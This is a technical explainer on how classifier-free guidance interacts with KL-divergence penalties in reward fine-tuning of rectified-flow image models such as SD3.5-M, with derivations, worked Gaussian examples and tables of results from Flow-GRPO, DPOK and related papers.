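# Classifier-free guidance and divergence control in reward-tuned diffusion models

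## Background: flow sampling, reward fine-tuning and guidance

Text-to-image generators such as Stable Diffusion turn random noise into a picture that matches a written prompt. Developers first train a base model on a very large collection of captioned images. Many then train it further with reinforcement learning, a stage called reward fine-tuning. The model generates images, a program called a reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. Because bad images can also score high, many methods add a divergence penalty, which grows as the tuned model moves away from the base model.

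Most of these generators also use classifier-free guidance, a change to the sampling procedure that makes images follow the prompt more closely. Guidance changes which images are generated without changing the network's weights, so the same weights give two quite different generators, one guided and one unguided. A limit on the distance from "the base model" therefore has to specify which one.

### From noise to image

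Most current image generators use a form of diffusion model called rectified flow. Training takes an image x_0 and a sample of Gaussian noise x_1 of the same size, and mixes them:

x_t = (1 − t) x_0 + t x_1

The mixture x_t is the clean image x_0 at t = 0 and pure noise x_1 at t = 1, and it moves between them in a straight line with velocity x_1 − x_0. The network receives x_t, t and the prompt, and learns to predict that velocity under a squared-error loss. Many pairs of image and noise can produce the same x_t, so the prediction with the lowest error is the average of their velocities.

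To generate a picture, a sampler starts from fresh noise at t = 1, evaluates the network, takes a short step back along the predicted velocity, and repeats until t reaches 0. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), a 2.5-billion-parameter model used in many of this field's experiments, takes 40 steps by default. Older diffusion models mix image and noise with other weights, and often predict the noise instead of the velocity. The difference is mostly one of convention, and *DiffusionNFT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives fixed formulas for converting one kind of prediction into another.

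### Making each step a choice

The procedure above is deterministic, so the same starting noise always gives the same image. Reinforcement learning needs variety, and it needs a probability for each choice the model makes, so that training can raise the probability of choices that led to a good result. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, obtained both by adding fresh noise at every step and correcting the direction of travel to make up for it:

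x_{t+Δt} = x_t + [v + (σ_t² / 2t)(x_t + (1 − t) v)] Δt + σ_t √|Δt| ε

Here v is the network's velocity, ε is fresh Gaussian noise, σ_t scales that noise, and Δt is negative because t runs down from 1 to 0. The extra term in the bracket pulls the sample towards more probable images just enough to offset the added noise. In the limit of small steps, the noisy and deterministic samplers produce the same distribution at every t. At 40 steps, Liu and colleagues could not tell the two samplers' images apart by eye.

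Each step is now a draw from a Gaussian. The network's velocity determines the mean and the sampler determines the spread, so the probability of any step can be computed with the standard Gaussian formula. Denoising can then be treated as a sequence of decisions. The state is the current noisy image, the prompt and the time; the action is the next, slightly cleaner image; and the reward comes only at the end. The tutorial *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also treats the denoising steps as a series of policies that any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can adjust.

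In Flow-GRPO the model generates 24 training images, called rollouts, for each prompt. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each image's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. It then adjusts the velocity so that the steps that led to above-average images become more probable and the steps that led to below-average images become less probable. Too little noise slowed learning, and far too much ruined the images until every reward was zero. Rollouts can be low quality. Liu and colleagues trained on 10-step images with visible colour drift and blurred detail, and still evaluated at 40 steps without loss. DiffusionNFT doesn't need step probabilities and learns only from finished images.

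### What the rewards measure

Five scores recur in this literature, as training rewards, as tests, or as both.

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) tests whether an image contains the objects its prompt describes, in the right number, colours and relative positions. It uses 553 template prompts, such as "a photo of a brown giraffe and a white stop sign". An object detector and a colour classifier mark each image right or wrong. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators 83% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. When Flow-GRPO uses GenEval as a reward, it gives partial credit, so an image with three giraffes earns 0.75 if the prompt specified four.

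OCR (optical character recognition) accuracy measures how closely the text in an image matches the text the prompt asked for. It is max(0, 1 − N/L), where N is the number of character edits needed to correct the image's text and L is the length of the target text.

PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are neural networks that predict human preference. PickScore was trained on people's choices between two images made from the same prompt, and its score reflects both fit to the prompt and visual quality. *Human Preference Score v2* (2023) introduced HPSv2, which is the image-and-text model CLIP fine-tuned on 798,090 human choices between pairs of images. Most recent papers use its version 2.1. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated images for alignment with the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness and then ranked them, which gave 136,892 compared pairs. ImageReward's scores can be negative.

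All of these are proxy rewards, which stand in for the quality that people want. The gap between reward and quality is clearest in GenEval, where a picture of four smeared but recognisable giraffes passes when the prompt is for four giraffes.

### Reward minus a penalty

Uehara and colleagues write the standard objective for a tuned model q as follows, except that they call the weight α where most papers on image models use β:

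maximise E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p_base)

The first term is the average reward of the images that q generates. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(q(x)/p_base(x)) over the same images. It is zero when the two models have the same distribution and grows as q produces images that the base model would rarely produce. Flow-GRPO applies it at each denoising step instead of once on the finished image.

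This objective has an exact solution:

q*(x) ∝ p_base(x) exp(r(x)/β)

The ideal tuned model is the base model with every image reweighted by its reward. If the base model generates two images equally often and one scores 0.1 higher, the ideal tuned model generates the higher-scoring image about 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 0.1, and about 148 times as often at β = 0.02. An image with zero probability under the base model keeps zero probability, however high its reward. So besides restraining training, p_base helps determine the ideal model, which changes with p_base even when the reward and β stay the same.

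The second term is useful because a learned reward model is reliable on images like those people judged for its training data, and optimisation tends to move away from such images. Uehara and colleagues warn that a tuned model can then generate unfamiliar images with a high predicted reward but a low real one.

Liu and colleagues measured the damage by training SD3.5-M with and without the penalty. Both runs raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.95, but they differed on DrawBench, a set of varied prompts outside the training task. On DeQA, a model that rates distortion and damaged texture, the base model scored 4.07, the run with the penalty 4.01, and the run without it 2.77. ImageReward rose from 0.87 to 1.03 with the penalty and fell to 0.44 without it. Training on text rendering produced the same pattern in milder form. OCR accuracy was 0.92 with the penalty and 0.93 without it, while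 DeQA scores were 4.06 and 3.66.

With PickScore as the reward, DeQA went up both with and without the penalty. But without the penalty, the model collapsed into a single style, and different starting noise gave nearly identical pictures. The quality scores did not reflect this because each rates one image at a time. The PickScore experiment is also a weak test of quality, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, since PickScore overlaps with the metrics used to evaluate the result.

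Liu and colleagues found that a run with a well-chosen β penalty reached the same reward as an unpenalised run but took longer to train. They also found that stopping the unpenalised run early was not equivalent to using the penalty.

### Guidance

Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, introduced guidance for models that generate images from class labels, and text-to-image models took it over with prompts in place of labels. It begins in pretraining. For a random fraction of the training examples, the prompt is swapped for an empty one, so the network also learns to predict the velocity when it has no prompt to go on. Ho and Salimans found that dropping the label 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well and that 50% was worse. The result is one network with two predictions: the conditional branch v_cond, given the prompt, and the null branch v_null, given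 the empty prompt. The sampler combines them:

v_w = v_null + w (v_cond − v_null)

The bracketed term is the part of the prediction due to the prompt, and the guidance scale w multiplies it. At w = 1, the null prediction cancels and the sampler follows the conditional prediction alone, which is sampling without guidance. Above 1, the sampler extrapolates beyond the conditional prediction. For example, if v_null is 2 and v_cond is 3 at some pixel, w = 4 gives a guided velocity of 6. Guidance takes two network evaluations per step, so a 40-step image takes 80.

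Papers define the guidance scale w in two ways. Ho and Salimans use (1 + w) v_cond − w v_null, where w = 0 means no guidance. Most newer papers, including *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (Floros, Koritska and colleagues, 2026), use a form where w = 1 means no guidance. Adding 1 to Ho and Salimans's value converts it to the newer form, so their w = 3 becomes w = 4.

In their results on 128-pixel ImageNet images, given here in the w = 1 convention, FID (a distance between the statistics of generated and real images) improved from 7.27 at w = 1 to 2.43 at w = 1.3, then worsened to 21.53 at w = 5. Over the same range, the Inception score, which is high when a classifier recognises the images with confidence, rose from 82 to 421. Strong guidance thus produces images that are easy to recognise but less varied than the data, because it pushes samples towards a sharpened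 version of the learned distribution. According to Floros and colleagues, guidance in text-to-image models usually improves agreement with the prompt but reduces diversity and, at large w, naturalness.

Users accept that trade because the unguided model performs poorly. Zheng and colleagues scored SD3.5-M with and without guidance before any reward training, and *GuidanceNFT* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the comparison at w = 1 and w = 4.

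| SD3.5-M before fine-tuning | Zheng and colleagues, no guidance | Zheng and colleagues, guided | *GuidanceNFT*, w = 1 | *GuidanceNFT*, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.283 | 0.636 |
| OCR accuracy | 0.12 | 0.59 | 0.113 | 0.532 |
| PickScore | 20.51 | 22.34 | 20.69 | 22.38 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.204 | 0.279 | 0.199 | 0.276 |
| ImageReward | −0.58 | 0.85 | −0.594 | 0.820 |

The two sets of measurements differ by up to 0.06 on OCR accuracy and 0.04 on GenEval, which is small compared with the effect of guidance. Guidance also adds more than reward fine-tuning usually does. In Zheng and colleagues' figures, it raises GenEval by 0.39 and OCR accuracy by 0.47. Flow-GRPO's training with the penalty then raised them by a further 0.32 and 0.33. Model size matters much less. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, with 8 billion parameters, scores 0.71 on GenEval with guidance and at a higher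 resolution, only 0.08 above the smaller model.

The objective, however, contains a single p_base, so it is unclear which model the tuned one should stay close to when the sampler is guided. For SD3.5-M, p_base could mean the conditional branch sampled on its own, which gets about a quarter of GenEval's prompts right, or the guided sampler that people use, which gets nearly two thirds right. Both use the same frozen weights, but a penalty that keeps the tuned model close to one doesn't necessarily keep it close to the other.

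## Guidance as a change of distribution

To measure how far a tuned model has moved from the guided base model, we need to know the guided base model's distribution. The guidance formula gives a velocity at each step, not a distribution over finished images. The usual way to get a distribution is to treat the guided velocity as the gradient of a density. The resulting density is simple and connects guidance to the reward objective, but a guided sampler does not draw from it.

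### The tilted density

The derivation uses the score, ∇ log p_t(x), which is the gradient of the log-density of noisy images and points towards more probable ones. In a rectified flow the score follows directly from the velocity:

∇ log p_t(x) = −(x + (1 − t) v) / t

Guidance mixes the conditional and null velocities with weights w and 1 − w. Because those weights add up to 1, the scores mix in the same way:

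score_w = w ∇ log p_t(x|c) + (1 − w) ∇ log p_t(x)

Here c is the prompt. The conditional branch supplies the score of p_t(x|c), the density of noisy images for that prompt, and the null branch supplies the score of p_t(x), the density over all prompts together. The right-hand side is the gradient of log[p_t(x|c)^w p_t(x)^(1−w)]. At t = 0, where no noise is left, this suggests that guidance aims at the tilted density

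p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x|c)^w p(x)^(1−w)

By Bayes' rule, p(x|c)/p(x) is proportional to p(c|x), the probability that image x belongs to prompt c. Substituting this gives an equivalent form:

p_w(x|c) ∝ p(x|c) p(c|x)^(w−1)

Guidance starts from the images the model would generate for the prompt and gives more weight to those that make the prompt easier to identify. At w = 4.5, if one image has twice the p(c|x) of another, guidance multiplies its weight relative to the other by 2^3.5, or about 11. Ho and Salimans wanted to produce this kind of effect without the separately trained image classifier used in an earlier method, classifier guidance. That method pushed samples along the classifier's gradient, which they replaced with the difference between the two branches.

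### Guidance as a second reward

The tilted density has the same form as the reward objective's solution, q* ∝ p_base exp(r/β). If p_base is the unguided density p(x|c) and the reward is β(w − 1) log p(c|x), the solution is exactly p_w. In this sense, guidance already applies a kind of reward tuning, with prompt matching as the reward.

The same substitution works when a developer fine-tunes on some other reward r and measures divergence from the guided density. Writing out the divergence gives

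KL(q ‖ p_w) = KL(q ‖ p(·|c)) − (w − 1) E_q[log p(c|x)] + constant

and the full objective becomes

E_q[r(x)] − β KL(q ‖ p_w) = E_q[r(x) + β(w − 1) log p(c|x)] − β KL(q ‖ p(·|c)) + constant

The left side has one reward and a guided reference, while the right side has two rewards and an unguided reference. Both have the same optimum, so using the guided reference is equivalent to adding a reward for matching the prompt, with weight β(w − 1). At β = 0.1 and w = 4.5, that weight is 0.35, and doubling p(c|x) has the same effect on the objective as raising r by about 0.24. At β = 0.02 and the same w, the equivalent increase in r is only about 0.05. Lowering β to get more reward therefore also weakens the prompt-matching reward relative to r.

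Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, worked out the same correspondence for control tasks, in which a diffusion model generates actions instead of images. The advantage A of an action is how much more future reward it brings than the current policy's average in the same situation. Frans and colleagues proved that multiplying a policy by any non-negative, increasing function f(A) gives a policy with at least as high an expected return. Raising f to a power w preserves this property. The optimum under a divergence penalty has this form too, as the old policy times exp(A)^(1/β), so w does the job of 1/β. (The exponent here is w instead of w − 1 because they measure from the null branch, not the conditional one.)

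This is useful in practice because a developer has to choose β before training but can change the guidance scale every time the model runs. Frans and colleagues trained one network on recorded actions, labelling each action as good or not according to whether its advantage was at least zero. They hid the label 10% of the time to train a null branch, then guided sampling towards the "good" label. On a simulated robot-arm task called square, this method succeeded 50% of the time, compared with 16% for the better of two other diffusion methods. On a large maze, it succeeded 75% of the time, while both of the others reached 98%.

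In a second set of experiments, the label was a goal to reach, and w = 1 meant simply imitating the recorded behaviour. Increasing w from 1 to 3 raised average success on 17 of 24 simulated tasks, lowered it on three and left four unchanged. Success rose from 4% to 30% on the largest point maze and from 13% to 37% on a cube-moving task with camera input, but many of the other changes were small compared with the variation between training runs.

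The theorem assumes that the guided sampler draws exactly from the tilted policy, but the experiments with the "good" label give reason to doubt this. For this label, f(A) is either 0 or 1, so f^w equals f and the tilted policy is the same for every w above zero. Frans and colleagues still found that changing w could improve performance. The improvement must come from errors in the network or from a difference between the tilted policy and the distribution the sampler actually draws from.

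### What a guided sampler draws

The derivation of the tilted density shows only that the guided score is correct for a tilted density at each noise level separately. But a diffusion sampler reaches the right distribution only if the densities at all noise levels come from adding noise to the same distribution of clean images, which is generally not true of the tilted densities.

*Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) describes the mismatch. Tilting the clean images and then adding noise multiplies the density of a noisy image x_t by the average of p(c|x_0)^w over the clean images x_0 it could have come from. Guidance tilts the noisy images directly, so it averages p(c|x_0) first and then raises the result to the power w. Suppose a noisy image is equally likely to have come from a clean image with p(c|x_0) = 0.9 or one with p(c|x_0) = 0.1.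 At w = 4.5, the average of the powers is 0.31, while the power of the average is 0.044. Guidance therefore undervalues this noisy image by a factor of about seven, even though it could still turn into a very good match.

Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, showed how large the error can be in an exactly solvable case. Their unconditional and conditional densities are Gaussians with the same mean and variances of 2 and 1, respectively. They compared the variance of the tilted density with that of two guided samplers, one that adds noise at each step and one that doesn't.

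| | Variance at guidance scale w | At w = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted density | 2/(w + 1) | 0.36 |
| Guided sampler with added noise | (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w − 1) | 0.25 |
| Guided deterministic sampler | 2^(1−w) | 0.09 |

Both samplers produce distributions narrower than the tilted density, and the two distributions differ. This difference matters for Flow-GRPO because its added noise leaves the distribution unchanged only if the score computed from the velocity is the true score of the samples' distribution at that time. With a guided velocity it generally isn't, so noisy training rollouts and deterministic test images can follow different distributions even at the same w. Bradley and Nakkiran note that the two samplers look similar in practice and leave the reason as an open question.

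In another example, the data form two well-separated clusters and the prompt selects one. The tilted density is then almost the same as the conditional density, so guidance should change almost nothing. But in simulation, both samplers shifted the cluster from its correct position, and the deterministic one also made it lopsided.

Bradley and Nakkiran also showed that, in the limit of small steps, each guided step of the noisy sampler equals an ordinary unguided step for the prompt followed by a Langevin step, which moves the image slightly along the score of a density and adds a little noise. That density is the tilted one with exponent 2w − 1 in place of w, so w = 4.5 corresponds to an exponent of 8. Many Langevin steps at one noise level would produce draws from this density, but because only one is taken before moving to the next noise level, the sampler never reaches that density.

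For the deterministic sampler, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the exact distribution. It is the tilted density multiplied by

exp(−½ w(w − 1) ∫ g(s)² ‖∇ log p_s(X_s|c) − ∇ log p_s(X_s)‖² ds)

where X_s is the path that ends at image x and g(s) sets the rate at which noise enters at time s. The integral adds up the squared disagreement between the two branches along the path, so the sampler rarely produces images whose paths run through regions of strong disagreement. The factor equals 1 at w = 1. It also drops out if the disagreement is the same everywhere, as it is for two Gaussians with equal variance. Otherwise it can grow quickly, since ½ w(w − 1) is already 7.9 at w = 4.5. Samples from a toy model with known scores closely matched the formula.

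Guidance can still be treated as a second reward after this correction, but the reward changes. If the reference is the deterministic guided sampler, the hidden reward is β(w − 1) log p(c|x) minus ½βw(w − 1) times the integral. The first term rewards images that match the prompt, and the second penalizes images that the base model could reach only through differences between its conditional and unconditional predictions.

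Recent analyses of flow matching, the family of methods that includes rectified flow, describe how this plays out along a path. Peng and Ma (2026), in *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching*, call the tilted density "only an instantaneous score interpretation". What remains true at each step is a relation between the branches, here with t falling from 1 to 0:

v_cond − v_null = −(t/(1 − t)) ∇ log p(c|x_t)

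Sampling moves against the velocity, so guidance adds a push towards higher p(c|x_t), and a guided step raises log p(c|x_t) at least as fast as an unguided step from the same point. But p(c|x_t) can keep rising after the sample has left the region where real images lie. Peng and Ma showed that, in a ring of Gaussian clusters, moving outward past a cluster makes its label more and more certain while the density falls to zero. The push can also squeeze neighbouring paths together, which reduces variety.

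Cai, Su and Wang (2026), in *Particle Dynamics of Flow Matching and Classifier-Free Guidance*, found that a guided path first moves toward an extrapolated mean. This is the overall mean plus w times the difference between the prompt's mean and the overall mean, so at w = 4.5 it lies well beyond the prompt's mean. If the path later comes close to a well-isolated cluster of images for the prompt, the difference between the two branches' predictions shrinks and the path behaves like an unguided one. The early overshoot therefore does less damage when the prompt's images are clearly separate from the rest.

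*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on the loss of variety in a Gaussian model. The researchers represent the images for a prompt as several Gaussian clusters and the unconditional images as one broad Gaussian, because unconditional images are usually cruder. Guidance multiplies each cluster's distance from the common centre by w. It then concentrates samples, up to the derived limit, around the image that the sampler would produce from zero starting noise. They found both effects in large pretrained image models, with only limited collapse.

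*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) gives a more general guarantee. It proves that, for a broad class of data distributions, the noisy guided sampler lowers the expected value of 1/p(c|x) compared with the unguided one, from any starting noise. Bad mismatches dominate this average, since an image with p(c|x) = 0.01 contributes 100 and one with 0.5 contributes 2. The theorem therefore supports the view that guidance removes images that clearly miss the prompt, but it gives less information about images that already match it. The paper also applies its framework to reward tuning. Reweighting the data by a reward gives a second score, and pushing samples along the difference between that score and the original provably raises the expected reward.

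Bradley and Nakkiran point out that guidance can also keep samples where the network's predictions are accurate, so some of its benefit may not come from a better target. In their toy example, a small trained network made errors away from the main cluster of the data, and guidance at w = 3 moved samples back to that cluster. For a real image model, p(x|c) has to mean the density the conditional branch has learned, which may differ from the density of real images.

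### A worked example

A case with one dimension shows how much the choice of reference matters. Let x be a single feature of an image, such as how red it is. Over all prompts, p(x) = N(0, 1), where the second number is the variance. For the prompt, p(x|c) = N(1, 0.25). The guidance scale is 4.5, and reward tuning multiplies a density by exp(2x), which means that r(x)/β = 2x. For two Gaussians with means m₁ and m₂ and variances s₁ and s₂, the divergence of the first from the second, in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms), is

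KL = ½ [s₁/s₂ + (m₁ − m₂)²/s₂ − 1 − ln(s₁/s₂)]

When Gaussians are raised to powers and multiplied, their inverse variances add, weighted by the powers. The guided density therefore has inverse variance 4.5 × 4 − 3.5 × 1 = 14.5, so its variance is 0.069. Its mean is 4.5 × 4 × 1/14.5 = 1.24. Without any reward tuning, guidance alone produces a divergence from the unguided base of ½ (0.276 + 0.233 − 1 + 1.288) = 0.40 nats.

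*Reward tuning alone.* Multiplying a Gaussian by exp(2x) raises its mean by twice its variance and leaves the variance unchanged. The unguided base has variance 0.25, so its mean moves from 1 to 1.5, and the KL divergence from the base is 0.5²/(2 × 0.25) = 0.50.

When reward tuning starts from the guided density, the same reward moves the mean only from 1.24 to 1.38, because guidance has removed most of the variation that reward tuning could use. The tuned density's divergence is 0.14 from the guided density and 0.57 from the unguided base.

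Reward tuning without guidance gives N(1.5, 0.25), and then applying guidance with an unchanged null density moves the mean to 4.5 × 4 × 1.5/14.5 = 1.86. The divergence is 1.77 from the unguided base and 2.79 from the guided one. These divergences are large because guidance raises the whole tuned density, including the reward factor, to the power 4.5, which turns exp(2x) into exp(9x). The new mean is also well past x = 1.33, where the original p(c|x) is highest and x best matches the prompt. If tuning had also multiplied the null density by exp(2x), the powers 4.5 and −3.5 would have left a single factor of exp(2x), and the result would have been the same as tuning from the guided density.

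| Density | Mean | Variance | KL from unguided base | KL from guided base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided base | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.09 |
| Guided base | 1.24 | 0.069 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Reward tuning from unguided base | 1.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.15 |
| Reward tuning from guided base | 1.38 | 0.069 | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Reward tuning from unguided base, then guidance | 1.86 | 0.069 | 1.77 | 2.79 |

The guided rows describe target densities, not sampler output. Solving the deterministic sampler's equation for these two Gaussians, as Bradley and Nakkiran did for theirs, gives a guided base with mean 1.51 and variance 0.002. Its divergence from the unguided base is 2.45 nats, compared with 0.40 for the target density. If the tuned model from the last row used the same sampler, its output would diverge from the guided base model's output by about 146 nats instead of 2.79, because both distributions are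 so narrow that they hardly overlap. These figures assume exact predictions and infinitely small steps, so they aren't estimates for a real image model, but they show that the tilted density can greatly understate the divergence of sampler output.

Even when only target densities are compared, the divergence between two networks depends on which of them is guided. The base model and the model tuned without guidance are 0.50 nats apart when both run unguided, 2.79 when both run at w = 4.5, 1.77 when only the tuned model is guided, and 1.15 when only the base model is guided. A penalty on velocities involves the same choice of guidance scales at every step. A divergence figure therefore means little without the guidance scales of both the tuned model and the reference.

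## The per-step penalty when the model has two branches

Neither the tuned model nor the reference has a usable formula for the probability density of a finished image, so training code can't compute the divergence between them directly. Instead, it compares the two models at each denoising step, where the comparison reduces to a squared difference between their velocities, either conditional or guided. At a guidance scale of w = 4.5, the guided difference can give a penalty 64 times as large as the conditional difference, or no penalty at all, depending on how tuning has changed the null branch.

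### From divergence to velocities

The per-step penalty for image models goes back at least to 2023, when Fan, Watkins and colleagues used it in *DPOK* when tuning Stable Diffusion v1.5 on ImageReward scores. They proved that the divergence between the tuned and original models' finished images is at most the sum of the divergences between their denoising steps, averaged over the noisy images the tuned model passes through.

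The tuned and reference models use the same sampler, so their Gaussian steps have the same variance s, and the divergence between them reduces to

KL = ‖m_θ − m_ref‖² / (2s)

where m_θ and m_ref are the means for the tuned and reference models, and the double bars denote the length of a vector.

In Flow-GRPO's noisy step, s = σ_t²|Δt|, and the mean contains the velocity multiplied by [1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t)] Δt. The rest of the mean depends only on the current noisy image and the time, so it cancels. Substituting gives

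KL_t = k_t ‖v_θ − v_ref‖², where k_t = (|Δt|/2) [1/σ_t + σ_t(1 − t)/(2t)]²

The weight k_t depends on the time and the noise schedule but not on the prompt or the network. For example, if σ_t is proportional to √(t/(1 − t)), then k_t is proportional to (1 − t)/t, and the penalty for the same velocity difference is 16 times as large at t = 0.2 as at t = 0.8. Models that predict noise instead of velocity have a penalty of the same form with a different weight, because the mean of their step is also linear in the prediction.

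Changing the network changes both its predictions and which noisy images the sampler reaches. The exact gradient of the summed penalty includes both effects. Fan and colleagues kept only the effect on the predictions, which takes less computation, and found that this worked well enough.

The guarantee about finished images holds only if the penalty measures the steps the sampler takes. If a guided sampler generates the rollouts but the penalty compares conditional velocities, the summed penalty doesn't bound the divergence of the guided generator, because it leaves out part of each guided step. It doesn't bound the divergence of the unguided generator either, because that generator would pass through different noisy images.

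### Adding up the shifts in the two branches

Let d_c and d_n be the changes that training has made to the conditional and null predictions at a given noisy image. The tuned network then predicts v_cond + d_c with the prompt and v_null + d_n without it. Putting these into the guidance formula and subtracting the base model's guided velocity leaves

D_w = w d_c + (1 − w) d_n

This is the shift in the guided velocity. It equals d_c + (w − 1)(d_c − d_n), so guidance keeps the conditional shift and adds w − 1 times the difference between the two shifts.

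An unguided penalty is k_t ‖d_c‖², and a guided penalty is k_t ‖D_w‖². The weight k_t is the same in both, so their ratio depends only on w and the shifts. At w = 4.5 it takes these values:

| Movement of the null branch | Shift in the guided velocity | Guided penalty relative to unguided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen: d_n = 0 | 4.5 d_c | 20.25 |
| Same shift: d_n = d_c | d_c | 1 |
| Opposite shift: d_n = −d_c | 8 d_c | 64 |
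| Cancelling shift: d_c = (1 − 1/w) d_n | 0 | 0 |

For general w, the first three ratios are w², 1 and (2w − 1)². If the shifts have equal length and the angle between them is θ, the ratio at w = 4.5 is 32.5 − 31.5 cos θ. Two unrelated shifts in a high-dimensional space are usually close to perpendicular, so their ratio is about 32.5. A moving null branch therefore gives a lower guided penalty than a frozen one only if it moves in a fairly similar direction to the conditional branch.

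The ratio also has no finite value when only the null branch moves. The unguided penalty is then zero, while the guided penalty is (w − 1)² k_t ‖d_n‖², or 12.25 k_t ‖d_n‖² at w = 4.5.

### Shifts that the penalty misses

In the table's last row, both branches have changed but the guided velocity hasn't. Suppose the conditional prediction at some pixel rises by 0.35 and the null prediction by 0.45. At w = 4.5, the guided prediction changes by 4.5 × 0.35 − 3.5 × 0.45 = 0. Guided rollouts follow the same path as before, so the reward doesn't change.

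The shift reappears as soon as someone samples at another scale. At evaluation scale u, the cancelling shift changes the guided velocity by

D_u = (1 − u/w) d_n

For the pixel above, the change is 0.35 at u = 1, 0.15 at u = 3 and −0.25 at u = 7. It is positive below the training scale and negative above it, so lowering the scale might brighten an image and raising it might darken it. A developer who monitored only the guided penalty would have no warning of either change.

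Training on a guided loss doesn't push the network towards a hidden shift, because the shift's changes to the conditional and null predictions have effects on the loss that cancel to first order. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the guided velocity, the chain rule gives a gradient of w g for the conditional prediction and (1 − w) g for the null prediction, or 4.5g and −3.5g at w = 4.5. If gradient descent could adjust the two predictions independently, it would move them in opposite directions, and the guided penalty would be about 52 times the unguided one.

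However, the same weights produce both predictions, so they are not independent. An update that improves the guided output for one noisy image can move both branches along the hidden direction at another, and the penalty does not reverse that movement. The null branch doesn't receive the prompt, so its shift at a given noisy image is the same for every prompt. For the shifts to cancel across prompts, the conditional branch's shift must also be the same for every prompt. Hidden shifts are therefore most plausible for changes that affect all prompts alike, such as a general increase in brightness.

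A second penalty at a different scale would detect shifts in the two branches that cancel at the first scale. The combined shift D_u changes linearly with u, so it can be zero at two scales only if d_c and d_n are both zero. Adding a penalty at w = 1 to a guided penalty needs no further network evaluations, because the guided penalty already requires both branches of both models.

### The same β with a guided or unguided penalty

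The choice of penalty also changes how far training moves the model. Suppose the null branch is frozen and the shifts are small enough for the expected reward to be linear, so that a guided shift D changes it by a·D, where a is a fixed vector. A developer who wants to limit movement of the guided output would choose D to maximise

a·D − β k_t ‖D‖²

The best shift is D = a/(2βk_t), which is the intended amount.

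With guided sampling and a guided penalty, D = w d_c, and training maximises

a·(w d_c) − β k_t ‖w d_c‖²

The solution is w d_c = a/(2βk_t). The guided output moves by the intended amount, and the conditional branch moves by 1/w of that amount.

With guided sampling and an unguided penalty, the reward still depends on w d_c but the penalty depends only on d_c:

a·(w d_c) − β k_t ‖d_c‖²

Now the solution is d_c = w a/(2βk_t). Guidance multiplies this by w again, so the guided output moves by w² a/(2βk_t), which is w² times the intended amount. One factor of w comes from the reward, which responds w times as strongly to the conditional shift as the penalty accounts for, and the other comes from sampling.

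If the intended shift at some pixel is 0.1, the two designs compare as follows at w = 4.5:

| | Guided penalty | Unguided penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the conditional velocity | 0.022 | 0.45 |
| Shift in the guided velocity | 0.10 | 2.03 |
| Penalty the code computes, divided by k_t | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Squared shift of the guided velocity | 0.01 | 4.10 |

With the unguided penalty, the reported divergence is about 20 times as large as with the guided penalty, but the guided step's actual divergence is 410 times as large. In a real run, the reward would usually flatten before the model moved that far. GenEval scores, for instance, can't exceed 1. The factor of w² therefore indicates the initial pressure on the model, not the final result.

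If the null branch is frozen, multiplying an unguided penalty's β by w² makes it exactly equivalent to a guided penalty with the original β. At w = 4.5, an unguided penalty needs β = 0.81 to match a guided penalty with β = 0.04. An unguided penalty with β = 0.04 is only as strong as a guided one with β of about 0.002. Two papers can thus report the same β but use penalties of very different strength.

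No such correction works if the null branch can move. The reward then contains the term (1 − w) a·d_n, which grows as the null prediction moves against a, while the unguided penalty contains no d_n. Under a linear reward there is no optimum, since training can always raise the reward by moving the null branch further. In practice, shared weights let the penalty limit this indirectly, because moving the null branch a long way also moves the conditional branch. A guided penalty still holds the guided output to the intended shift, although many combinations of d_c and d_n produce that shift.

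If the penalty compares the tuned model's guided velocity with the reference's conditional velocity, the two already differ by (w − 1)(v_cond − v_null) before training starts. With the values from the earlier guidance example, v_null = 2 and v_cond = 3, the gap at w = 4.5 is 3.5, and the initial penalty is 12.25 k_t. Training can reduce this penalty by undoing guidance, even if that doesn't increase the reward.

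### What the published pipelines penalise

Papers on reward fine-tuning usually write the model as p_θ and the velocity as v_θ, without indicating whether these include guidance. Readers often have to infer this from the code and documentation.

The evidence conflicts on whether DPOK's penalty is guided. Fan and colleagues define a guided noise prediction for sampling, then write the penalty as the divergence between the tuned and pretrained models' steps for a prompt. They don't specify whether those steps are guided. If p_θ is the distribution the sampler draws from, the penalty is guided. But in *DLPO*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2024) say DPOK implements the penalty as the distance between the tuned and pretrained noise predictions given the prompt, which would make it unguided.

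Chen and colleagues' description is weak evidence on this point. They were adapting reward fine-tuning to a speech generator, WaveGrad 2, and their equations use a single text-conditioned prediction, so they may have left guidance out. Their penalty formula also omits the square and the weight k_t. If DPOK's code did use an unsquared distance, guidance with a frozen null branch would multiply the penalty by w instead of w².

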